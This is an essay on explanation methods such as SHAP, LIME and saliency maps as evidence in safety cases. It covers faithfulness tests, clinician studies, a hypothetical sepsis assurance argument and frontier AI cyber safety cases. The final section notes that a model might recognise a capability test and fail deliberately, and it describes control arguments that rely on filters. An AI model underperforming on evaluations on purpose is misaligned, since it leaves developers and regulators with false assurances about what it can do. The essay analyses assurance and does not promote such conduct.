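An explanation can identify an influential input and still mislead if the reader thinks it pushed the prediction up when it pushed it down. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, took the word or image region with the largest weight in each explanation, removed it, and checked whether the model's confidence moved the right way. If removing a supposedly supportive word made the model *more* confident, they counted a violation. Across six tasks and nine datasets, the average violation rates included these:

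| Explanation | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention multiplied by its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

The Burden of Proof gives a rate of 28–48% for raw attention, depending on the model and dataset. The result for transformers looks even worse when compared with random rankings, which attention beat by only about one percentage point. The paper also says that adding gradients reduces the rate to single digits, but on average this was true only of the simpler models.

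Raw attention weights show only size, so the test measures what happens when people read a high weight as support, as they usually do. SHAP scores do have signs, but the signs aren't necessarily useful. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. The sizes of the scores and effects had a modest rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28, but their directions had no significant correlation.

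### When the tests disagree

Liu and colleagues found that standard faithfulness measures failed to detect wrong directions. Two of the most common measures can also contradict each other. Sufficiency asks how much of the model's score remains if we keep only the inputs that an explanation selects, and comprehensiveness asks how much the score falls if we remove them. Suppose a sepsis model uses three inputs and, with invented numbers, gives these scores:

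| Inputs available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Lactate, blood pressure and temperature | 0.9 |
| Lactate only | 0.5 |
| Blood pressure only | 0.2 |
| Lactate and temperature | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure and temperature | 0.8 |

One explanation attributes the alert to lactate, and another attributes it to blood pressure. Keeping only lactate preserves more of the score than keeping only blood pressure, so the lactate explanation rates higher on sufficiency. But removing lactate lowers the score by 0.1, while removing blood pressure lowers it by 0.3, so the blood pressure explanation rates higher on comprehensiveness. The two measures rank the explanations differently because blood pressure raises the score mainly in combination with temperature.

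*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that these two measures and a third, which checks how well the scores predict changes in the output, can each reverse the others' rankings. It treats the measures as different ways of making a vague requirement precise, and proposes choosing among them based on what the explanation is for. The hospital has already partly done this by deciding that doctors should name the input whose change would lower the score most, which is close to comprehensiveness for a single input. In this example the correct answer is blood pressure, even if a supplier can truthfully report that lactate has the better sufficiency score.

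Sarpong and Commey point out that people sometimes assess faithfulness by checking whether the scores add up correctly, which some methods guarantee by design. Exact SHAP is one of these methods, so a perfect result would show the hospital only that the software had done the arithmetic correctly.

### Looking for planted faults

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by building a model with a known fault and checking whether an explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every training X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a model could estimate age from the tag. They also used stripes and blurred backgrounds as signals. They counted a model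 as faulty if adding the signal to other images changed its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

The saliency maps highlighted the tag when someone already suspected it and examined images that contained it. They were much less useful for blur, which has no distinct shape. They also wrongly highlighted the tag in models that did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, four attribution methods averaged 0.71 to 0.88 on faulty models and 0.73 to 0.81 on normal ones, so a person could hardly use those maps to tell the two kinds of model apart.

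They then showed dog-breed classifiers to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants received a warning about possible false signals and others did not. All rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". The median ratings for faulty models were:

| What participants saw | Without a warning | With a warning |
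|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Even without a warning, SmoothGrad maps made people more cautious about faulty models, which they gave a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for normal models. But a 3 is noncommittal, and a hospital needs someone to reject a faulty model. Only people who had a warning and could look up a score for the suspicious concept rejected the faulty models.

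Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain information people fail to notice. For each planted fault in a set of simple drawings, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 normal ones. They also trained a program to distinguish the two groups using only their saliency maps. On models it had not seen, the program was right 72% to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The result shows that the maps contain information about the fault, but it helps an auditor less than it might seem to, because the program learned from dozens of models with the same planted fault, and a hospital looking for an unknown fault has no such collection.

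Recent proposals also try to replace inspection by eye. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a mistake to regions of particular training images. In its experiment, the method increasingly pointed to a patch as the patch was added to more training pictures of dogs. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) object that auditors who look at maps one by one assume that people can see the false cue. For example, a network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features it uses. Achara and colleagues propose an automated statistical comparison of many maps.

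The sepsis model is easier to audit in one way, because its inputs have names. If it relies on blood-culture orders, a bar labeled "blood-culture orders" can appear on the chart. The hospital could run its own blinded study by training a copy of the model to depend on those orders and counting how many doctors object to that dependence without a hint.

### Faults that attribution did find

Published successes mostly involve cues that people can see and name. When Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016, they used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They had chosen the training photographs to create this fault. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 students trusted the classifier, and afterwards only 3 did. Nobody had told the students about the snow, so the result is more encouraging than that of the 2022 study of dog breeds,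 though the group was much smaller.

Saliency maps have also revealed faults that nobody planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used them to find that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag in the corner of many horse pictures. When DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the maps highlighted features outside the lungs, including text markers at the edges of the images. The researchers then edited X-rays to check that the markers affected the predictions.

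That last step turns a suspicion into evidence. If SHAP ranked blood-culture orders first among the sepsis model's inputs, the hospital could delete the orders from past records and count how many alerts disappeared. The experiment would be convincing even if SHAP had found the fault by luck. If the chart shows nothing suspicious, the hospital can't run this experiment, because nobody knows what to delete.

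It is also hard to say how often attribution succeeds, because people publish the faults they find and cannot count the ones their saliency maps missed. Adebayo and colleagues mention a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. The scanner does not appear as an object in the X-ray, so it is unclear what a saliency map could have highlighted.

### Correlated inputs and the Bank of England's experiment

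In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, writing in their own names on the Bank of England's staff blog, reported a larger test on tabular data. They generated datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 inputs, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. They trained four types of model, including a linear regression and a neural network, and ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. They then compared each ranking with the weights used to generate the data, and repeated the procedure 500 times.

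When the inputs were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true weights. With correlated inputs, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In some runs, agreement was below zero. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. The correlations had a median size of only about 0.20, and medical data could easily contain stronger ones.

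Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods obscure what drives a model. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it measures the methods against what drives the *outcome*. If two inputs carry similar information, a model may learn to rely on the one with the smaller true weight, and a faithful explanation should then rank that one higher. *XAI-Units* (2025) raises the same objection to synthetic benchmarks in general, since an imperfectly trained model isn't guaranteed to match the rule behind its data. A better experiment would compare each ranking with what the trained model does when someone changes its inputs.

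The result is still a strong reason to avoid one common use of SHAP. A hospital that read the chart as a list of what causes sepsis, or even of what best predicts it, could be badly wrong. Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting scores for groups of related inputs and testing how a model responds to structured "what if" changes in its inputs, instead of relying mainly on attribution.

### Choosing between methods that disagree

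A data scientist with one real dataset has no true weights to check attributions against, and may only notice that SHAP and LIME give different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how far popular methods agree on which inputs are most important, how those inputs rank, and whether each raises or lowers the prediction. The methods often disagreed. Many data scientists told the researchers that they resolved such conflicts with rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

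Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, since they may measure different things, as they did for the patient with a lactate of 4. Agreement wouldn't prove them right either, because interventional SHAP and LIME both run the model on artificial patients, and unrealistic combinations of inputs could distort both results in the same way. A supplier can also try several methods and submit the most reassuring chart, so the hospital should choose the method and its settings before seeing any results. A determined supplier could even build a discriminatory model whose explanations look harmless, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated in 2020.

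### What people do with explanations

Technical users misread these tools too, even though examining models is their job and they have more time for it than a doctor on a ward. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a type of model designed to be readable, then surveyed 197 people about the same tools. Participants tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

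The trial closest to the hospital's situation tested whether explanations help clinicians diagnose patients correctly. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some clinicians saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and others from a deliberately biased one. Half also saw heatmaps that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray. Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%.

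| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The heatmaps were supposed to help clinicians notice when the model was using the wrong evidence. With them, clinicians recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, which could be due to chance. The cases were written vignettes, and clinicians treating real patients might take more care or have less time to do so.

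In a newer study that used SHAP itself, *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 63 surgeons and physicians a model's advice about ordering blood for operations. The doctors moved further towards the advice when it came with a SHAP chart, and further still when the chart came with a written clinical explanation. This measures how persuasive the explanations were, but whether they improved the doctors' decisions depends on how often the advice is right.

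A trial of the sepsis display would therefore need both false alarms and genuine cases, and a comparison group of doctors who see the alerts without SHAP scores. If the doctors who see the scores act on more alerts of both kinds, the display has made the model more convincing without helping them tell when it is wrong.

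## Attribution in published assurance cases, and what a sound argument needs

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, put explanation methods into a safety argument and stated which claim each one supports. Their neural network supports decisions about when to take a patient off a ventilator, using 25 inputs to predict whether the patient will be ready in the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of pneumonia.

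### A safety argument for weaning patients from ventilation

The argument is a partial GSN diagram. Its top claim is that the model meets the safety requirement "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely", where extubation means removing a breathing tube. Unlike Ward and Habli's pattern, it contains no claim that the model is interpretable. Explanations serve only as evidence for claims about how well the developers trained and checked the model.

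Jia and colleagues first had to justify using a model that needs explaining. They compared six kinds of model by the probability that each would rank a randomly chosen patient from one class above one from the other. The network scored 0.923, and logistic regression, which people can interpret directly, scored 0.827. They chose the network for its performance and examined it with three methods, none of which was SHAP.

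| Method | What it found | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, which estimate how each training patient affected a prediction | Of the 15 training patients who did most to worsen one prediction, three had needed the tube put back | The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement |
| DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks | Sedation level and oxygen setting ranked highest, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero | The model relies on clinically valid factors |
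| DiCE, which generates counterfactual examples | Three altered versions of one patient reversed the prediction, the smallest by changing five inputs | The model is robust |

The middle column contains measured claims and the right-hand column useful ones, so each row needs a warrant.

Jia and colleagues used influence functions to help decide whether to train on patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then randomly picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without these patients was right. Finding three such patients among the 15 is hard to interpret without knowing how common they were in the training data. If they made up a fifth of it, we would expect three by chance. Comparing the networks on every patient they disagreed about would have supported the choice far better than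 studying one closely.

DeepLIFT has better support, because the argument claims separately that the method is a reasonable choice and that clinical evidence supports its ranking of the inputs. The top inputs matched a published weaning checklist and clinicians' opinions. However, Jia and colleagues justified choosing DeepLIFT by its general advantages over plain gradients, such as handling regions where the output is flat. They did not test whether its scores matched what this particular network computes. DeepLIFT also needs a reference case, and theirs combined the lowest recorded value of every input, which may describe a patient who could not exist.

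Agreement with clinicians also leaves open whether the network detects a patient's readiness or a clinician's decision that the patient is nearly ready. The third most important input was the ventilator's mode, which clinicians choose themselves and may change because they have already made that decision. The ranking would look equally sensible either way. The sepsis model's use of blood-culture orders raises the same problem.

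The robustness claim has a different flaw. For one patient, the network gave a score of 0.93, and any score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. DiCE found three altered versions of that patient's inputs, which scored 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. Jia and colleagues took five as the minimum number of inputs that had to change, and concluded that the prediction was robust for this patient. But an example that changes five inputs shows only that those five changes are enough to reverse the prediction. Robustness requires that no smaller change would reverse it, and three examples can't establish that. All three lowered the same pressure setting, changed the ventilator's mode and added a successful breathing trial. Running the network again with just those changes, or only one of them, would have tested whether a smaller change was enough.

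Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient cannot show that the whole model is robust, and their diagram marks that part as unfinished. They also give broader reasons why explanation methods are not sufficient alone:

- Researchers have no agreed way to evaluate the methods, and published evaluations have reached different verdicts on the same ones.
- An explanation describes what a model does, so clinicians still have to judge whether the model *should* do it.
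- Explanations contribute nothing to some necessary claims, such as that the software gives the same prediction whenever it receives the same inputs.

They would therefore add static analysis, test coverage measures, formal verification and, in many cases, clinical trials. They also want developers to regenerate the explanations whenever the model changes.

### A proposed framework for the NHS

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* applies explanation methods to the whole life of a product. Its author, Robert Gigiu, is a nurse and independent researcher, and the framework is a proposal, not an NHS standard. It builds on two existing standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Instead of inventing new documents, Gigiu specifies which explanations should go into the existing ones at five checkpoints:

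| Checkpoint | Output and destination | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | SHAP scores combined over many patients, for the hazard log | Measured: the model appears to depend on certain inputs |
| Validation and verification | SHAP or LIME for single cases, with sensitivity and counterfactual checks, for the risk management file | Useful: the model's reasoning matches clinical expectations |
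| Clinical evaluation | Explanations that clinicians review, for the evaluation report | Useful: clinicians can interpret and use them |
| Risk control | A summary of the findings, for the safety case | Useful: the remaining risks are acceptable |
| Surveillance after release | Changes in explanations over time, for the monitoring reports | Measured: the explanations have shifted |

SHAP is most convincing at the beginning and end of this list, where its output only has to start an investigation. A suspicious chart is a good enough reason to log a hazard, and if the chart is misleading, the hospital has wasted some time. In the middle rows, the same chart would help to close a question, so a misleading one could let a fault through. The validation row needs evidence that SHAP is faithful to the model. The sensitivity checks listed beside it are stronger evidence because they change the inputs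 and run the model.

The clinical evaluation could provide strong evidence if the clinicians have to spot planted errors, but only weak evidence if they just say that an explanation seems reasonable. The risk-control summary adds no new evidence, so it can be no stronger than the findings it summarises.

Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis model. SHAP scores suggest that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The safety team logs the hazard that the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. Developers then add to the training data and retrain the model. New SHAP scores show a better balance, and LIME explanations of individual predictions fit expected physiology. Both go into the safety case as validation evidence.

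Logging the hazard was a good use of SHAP, but the evidence that the developers fixed it is much weaker. The hazard was that the model would miss patients, but the new evidence only covers the balance of scores. With correlated inputs, retraining can rearrange the scores while the model misses exactly the same patients. To show that the risk had fallen, the developers would have to count how many unusual cases the model missed before and after retraining. They also used SHAP both to identify the hazard and to help dismiss it, so any blind spot in SHAP would affect both steps.

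The framework still improves on "we ran SHAP". It gives each output a purpose and a place where a reviewer can find it. Gigiu recommends linking each chart to an exact version of the model and data, reporting how stable the explanations are, and giving clinicians simpler outputs than developers. He says explanations should complement tests of performance and bias, although elsewhere he calls explanations "core safety evidence". Nobody has yet tried the framework in a working NHS hospital, and he suggests starting with lower-risk uses such as clinical documentation.

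Suppliers who also sell in the EU have some time for such trials. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication for legal and data-governance teams, reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028.

### What turns a chart into evidence

The Burden of Proof would have authors answer four questions before they use an explanation in an assurance case. Possible answers for the sepsis display are:

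| Question | Answer for the sepsis display |
|---|---|
| What does the method discard? | SHAP gives one number per input, so it hides how inputs work together |
| When is the simplification reliable? | When the background patients resemble those on the wards and inputs are not too strongly correlated |
| What would break those conditions? | A new laboratory analyser, a change in who gets a lactate test, or a new version of the model |
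| What shows that the conditions hold now? | Tests on recent alerts and checks on incoming data |

The newsletter's clinical example shows why the first two questions matter. A LIME explanation lists two biomarkers as the main reasons for a patient's high risk, but the model relies on how they interact with the patient's age. If LIME generated too few variations with different ages, its simple formula will miss the interaction, and the chart will not show the omission.

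A careful author could answer the first three questions without running the model. Only the fourth requires an experiment, so most of the evidence has to come from it. The questions also don't cover the person reading the chart. *The Explainability Trilemma* partly fills this gap with a question about the explanation's role in a decision, since an error that is tolerable in a review after an incident might be dangerous at the bedside. For the ward, the hospital also needs evidence that doctors make better decisions with the chart than without it.

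The same questions apply when a team picks its tool from a list. The Alan Turing Institute runs an online catalogue that matches techniques to goals such as fairness, explainability and robustness. The catalogue is a sensible place to find candidates, but a technique's listing under "explainability" is not evidence that it has made a particular system explainable.

### Rebuilding the sepsis argument

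What follows is hypothetical: the hospital, its tests and all the results are invented. The hospital drops "the system is explainable" and claims something narrower that affects patients:

- **Claim:** on this hospital's adult wards, SHAP scores shown with version 3.2's alerts help trained doctors to reject wrong alerts.
  - **Claim:** the display rarely names the wrong input as the main reason for an alert.
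    - **Evidence:** a faithfulness test on 300 recent alerts.
  - **Claim:** doctors reject more wrong alerts with the scores than without them.
    - **Evidence:** a randomised study with 90 doctors.
  - **Claim:** if the inputs change enough to make the scores unreliable, staff will notice and hide the scores.
    - **Evidence:** monitoring records and a rehearsal.

The first claim, that the scores are faithful, still matters even if a study supports the second, that doctors catch more wrong alerts. A study can cover only a small sample of alerts, and the hospital needs a reason to expect the same benefit from the rest, which faithful scores would provide.

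### Three hundred alerts without a failure

For the faithfulness test, engineers replace one input at a time in each alert with a reading from a similar past patient who triggered no alert, and record how far each replacement lowers the model's score. The display fails if replacing the input it shows as the main reason lowers the score by less than half of the largest drop. The hospital sets this rule before the test and draws 300 alerts at random from the past six months, with no more than one per patient.

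If the display fails on a proportion p of alerts, the probability of no failures in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

With no failures, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a result with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability would also depend on what people believed beforehand.

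The result is strong evidence by the confirmation measures described earlier, because a display that failed on 5% of alerts would have about one chance in five million of passing all 300. But even a good display that failed on only 0.5% of alerts would have just a 22% chance of passing them all. The hospital might therefore decide in advance to accept one failure, which would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 alerts without a failure.

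Each patient is used only once to keep the results independent. Ten alerts for the same patient in one night would probably all pass or all fail, so they would provide little more evidence than one. The sample must also resemble the alerts that doctors will see. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, treats a measured failure rate as a proxy for the real one and warns that failures are not spread evenly over a model's inputs. In the earlier example, 50 of 2,000 patients were on dialysis, so a sample of 300 would include only seven or eight. Even if all eight passed, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 31%. The hospital could test more dialysis patients separately or limit its claim to everyone else.

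Some alerts have no single main reason. If either of two abnormal readings would trigger the alert on its own, the alert still fires when only one is replaced. The hospital should count such alerts separately, because a pass or a failure on them would be meaningless.

They also provide a reason to use SHAP, which would divide the credit between the two readings. Otherwise, the hospital could display the results of the replacements directly. With 40 inputs, that would take only 40 extra runs of the model per alert, and the main reason would be correct by definition. Attributions have often failed in published experiments, so this simpler display deserves its own trial.

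### Whether doctors catch wrong alerts

How well doctors catch a model's mistakes matters across medical AI. In a talk listed for the Safety Critical Systems Club's November 2026 seminar, *Safety Assurance for AI Systems*, Ranj Zuhdi of SDLC Compliance asked how much of the risk from AI failures manufacturers can pass to users "in the name of human oversight". A manufacturer who relies on doctors to catch mistakes also needs evidence that they do.

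In the hypothetical study, each doctor judges 20 past alerts, ten for patients who had sepsis and ten for patients who did not. The hospital assigns 30 doctors at random to each of three groups. One group sees no scores, another sees the real ones, and a third sees scores taken from a different patient's alert. The third group is included because any chart might make doctors more careful, whatever its content.

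| What doctors saw | Wrong alerts rejected | Genuine alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 120 of 300 (40%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Another patient's scores | 126 of 300 (42%) | 252 of 300 (84%) |
| Real scores | 165 of 300 (55%) | 267 of 300 (89%) |

The real scores raise the rejection of wrong alerts by 15 percentage points, and the misplaced scores raise it by only two, so most of the benefit seems to come from the scores' content. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic, since clinicians in the earlier trial of heatmaps recovered little of the accuracy they had lost because of a biased model.

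The 300 judgements in each cell are not independent, because ten come from each doctor and some doctors are more sceptical than others. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's judgements are. With m = 10 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The 95% interval for the 15-point gain widens from 7–23 points to 4–26, which is still above zero.

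The figures for genuine alerts are less reassuring. Acceptance fell by only one point, but the adjusted interval runs from a fall of eight points to a rise of six. If 20 of every 100 alerts are genuine, the scores would prevent about 12 needless examinations per 100 alerts, but might also lead doctors to dismiss one or two more patients with sepsis. Narrowing the margin of error to three points would take about five times as many judgements. Until then, the hospital can claim that the scores help doctors reject wrong alerts, but not that they do so safely.

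### Monitoring for changed inputs

Both tests used past alerts, so they support the claim only while new patients and measurements resemble the old ones. Software can check for unfamiliar values, changed units and a rise in missing results. It can also track the SHAP scores. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses shifts in attribution scores to monitor a model without labelled outcomes. This would suit the hospital, which may not learn for days whether a patient had sepsis.

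Such monitoring can miss a fall in the alerts' accuracy, because a SHAP score depends only on the model, the patient's inputs and the background data. If a new treatment changed which patients went on to develop sepsis but left their measurements looking the same, the scores would not change, even though more of the alerts might now be wrong. To catch this, the hospital has to compare alerts with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

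Engineers could also repeat the faithfulness test on 25 new alerts each month. If the failure rate had risen to 10%, they would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one failure in that month's sample. If it had risen to only 2%, the chance would be 40%, so a slow increase could go unnoticed for several months.

An alarm is useful only if somebody responds. Engineers could rehearse the response by feeding the monitor temperatures in kelvin and timing how long staff took to hide the scores. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes safety cases as a shared understanding of how people should manage safety, not just a document. A written monitoring plan would be of little use if nobody on the night shift had the authority to switch off the display.

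### Warrants and remaining doubts

The rebuilt argument depends on four warrants, and they are not equally well supported:

| Warrant | Support |
|---|---|
| Future alerts will resemble the 300 in the test | Random sampling and monthly checks |
| The input whose replacement lowers the score most is what doctors need to know | The study suggests that it helps, but did not test alternatives |
| Doctors on a busy ward will judge alerts as they did in the study | None |
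| Staff will respond to an alarm before the scores mislead many doctors | One rehearsal |

Bloomfield and Rushby say that confidence in an assurance case depends on residual doubts as well as positive and negative evidence, so the hospital should list its remaining defeaters openly. The most obvious gap is in the third warrant. Doctors who know they are taking part in a study may look harder at each alert than they normally would at four in the morning. After six months of mostly accurate charts, they could also stop checking them, which a study lasting a few days would not detect. A trial on a few wards, with the nurse's paper chart still in use as a backup, would address both doubts.

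Another defeater concerns SHAP itself. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue that SHAP provably lacks rigour and that such methods can mislead decision-makers. The faithfulness test provides statistical evidence that the resulting errors are rare on this hospital's alerts, but it does not refute the objection, because a doctor could still encounter such an error.

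The hospital cannot eliminate every doubt of this kind. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* accepts that some uncertainty will always remain for complex systems in complex environments, and recommends revisiting the argument repeatedly. The hospital should review its argument whenever the sepsis model has a new version, the model is used on a new group of patients, or a monthly check fails.

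The narrower claim doesn't cover whether patients can understand the alerts, whether the model treats different groups fairly, or whether its predictions are accurate enough to justify using it, and the hospital has no evidence here on any of these. The argument also covers only alerts the model raises. When the model misses a patient with sepsis, there is no alert and no chart, so the doctor has nothing to question.

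## From capability tests to safety claims in frontier AI

The hospital could test its claims about the SHAP display by counting the display's errors. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, often want to claim that a model *cannot* do something, such as help an amateur break into a power company's network. Their evidence is usually a test that the model failed, but a model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with what an attacker could get it to do.

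### Four kinds of argument

Researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four types. The examples in the last column apply them to an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software:

| Argument | What the developer claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | It cannot write a working exploit |
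| Control | It could not cause one given the measures around it | Filters would stop an exploit from reaching the user |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but behaves well | It refuses to write exploits for criminals |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers say it is safe | A trusted AI system has reviewed it |

They expected developers to move down the table as models became more powerful. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched a possible early case, which lists several dangerous capabilities as "red lines" and offers evidence that the model has not crossed them. They did not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-future models. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, adopted safety cases as a research topic in the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

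Inability is the simplest of the four arguments. If a model can't write a working exploit, it doesn't matter who uses it or whether its filters work. But the claim covers everything any realistic user could get the model to do, and testers may not have found all of it.

### A cyber safety case, from claim to score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. Slightly simplified, the main branch runs as follows:

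- **Claim:** deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - **Claim:** even without safeguards, the model would not make attackers better at conventional attacks.
    - **Claim:** it cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
      - **Claim:** the model scores below the apprentice's threshold on two sets of hacking challenges.
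        - **Evidence:** the evaluation results.

The third claim is a *risk model*, which combines an attacker, a method and a target. The attacker might be a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks to spend on the attack, or an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. Developers would write several risk models and test at least the easiest ones, reasoning that an AI model that can't help with a simple attack probably can't help with a difficult one.

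A model's failure at an easy task is weak evidence that it would fail at a harder one, because what is easy for people may not be easy for a model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, reports that the model averaged 100% on challenges about finding and exploiting software flaws but only 52% on evading detection. Such a model could fail at a simple attack that required evasion and succeed at a harder one that didn't.

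Nobody can test a model by letting an amateur use it to attack a real power station, so Goemans and colleagues use *proxy tasks*, which are feasible to test and should predict the real ability. Their tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. A computer can grade these by checking whether the player found the text.

A score means little without a comparison. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the challenges with internet search and 20% with the model's help, while apprentices solve 35%. The model helps non-experts, but doesn't make them as good as apprentices. Without testing apprentices, the 20% score could not support that claim. Even a careful experiment may get the baseline wrong, because volunteers don't have the motives or constraints of real criminals.

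### Getting the model to do its best

*Elicitation* is testers' effort to draw out a model's full capability. For the most demanding risk models, Goemans and colleagues want testers to try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build software that lets it work through long tasks, and train it further on examples of success. Testers should continue until more effort brings little improvement.

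A model's failure on a capability test is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability when the testers have tried thoroughly to elicit that ability. Suppose a model without the ability fails with probability 0.95. If the testers try only a few simple prompts, a model with the ability might still fail with probability 0.6, and the failure scores just 0.23 on the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure of evidential support. If thorough elicitation reduces that 0.6 to 0.1, the same failure scores 0.81. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why the same failure on the same challenges can be much stronger evidence from one laboratory than from another.

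How hard testers should try to elicit a model's capabilities depends on the attacker in the risk model. An amateur won't retrain the AI model, but a government might train it on a private database of software flaws that testers can't match. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for this. They also accept audits and compliance with elicitation guidelines as indirect evidence, though this process evidence supports the test score but doesn't replace it.

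The developer therefore needs several claims besides the score itself. Each one rules out a way in which the model could fail the benchmark and still be dangerous:

| What the developer must show | What could otherwise be true |
|---|---|
| The risk models cover the easiest routes to harm | The model can't attack a power station but can run a convincing phishing campaign |
| The proxy tasks predict real ability | The challenges are harder than many real break-ins |
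| The thresholds match real attackers | Apprentices would have scored just as badly |
| The set-up matches how attackers would use the model | Testers used a chat window, but attackers would build an autonomous agent |
| The results are accurate | The grading program rejected correct answers |
| The testers drew out the model's full capability | Better tools would have doubled the score |
| The model did not hold back | It recognised the test and failed deliberately |

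Evaluators may also face commercial pressure to pick tasks that the model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues recommend that outsiders check the selection. They leave some claims as assumptions, including that poor elicitation and deliberate failure are the only important reasons for a score to be too low.

### From past attacks to future ones

The other branch of the template contains the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Nobody can write a test for an attack method that doesn't exist yet, so the evidence consists of a system for monitoring attacks, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues attach these items directly to the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that no argument connects the evidence to the claim.

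A plan for responding to an attack shows, at best, that the developer would limit the damage. That is a different and weaker claim than saying there will be no attack. An author who had to write out the warrant would probably have noticed the difference.

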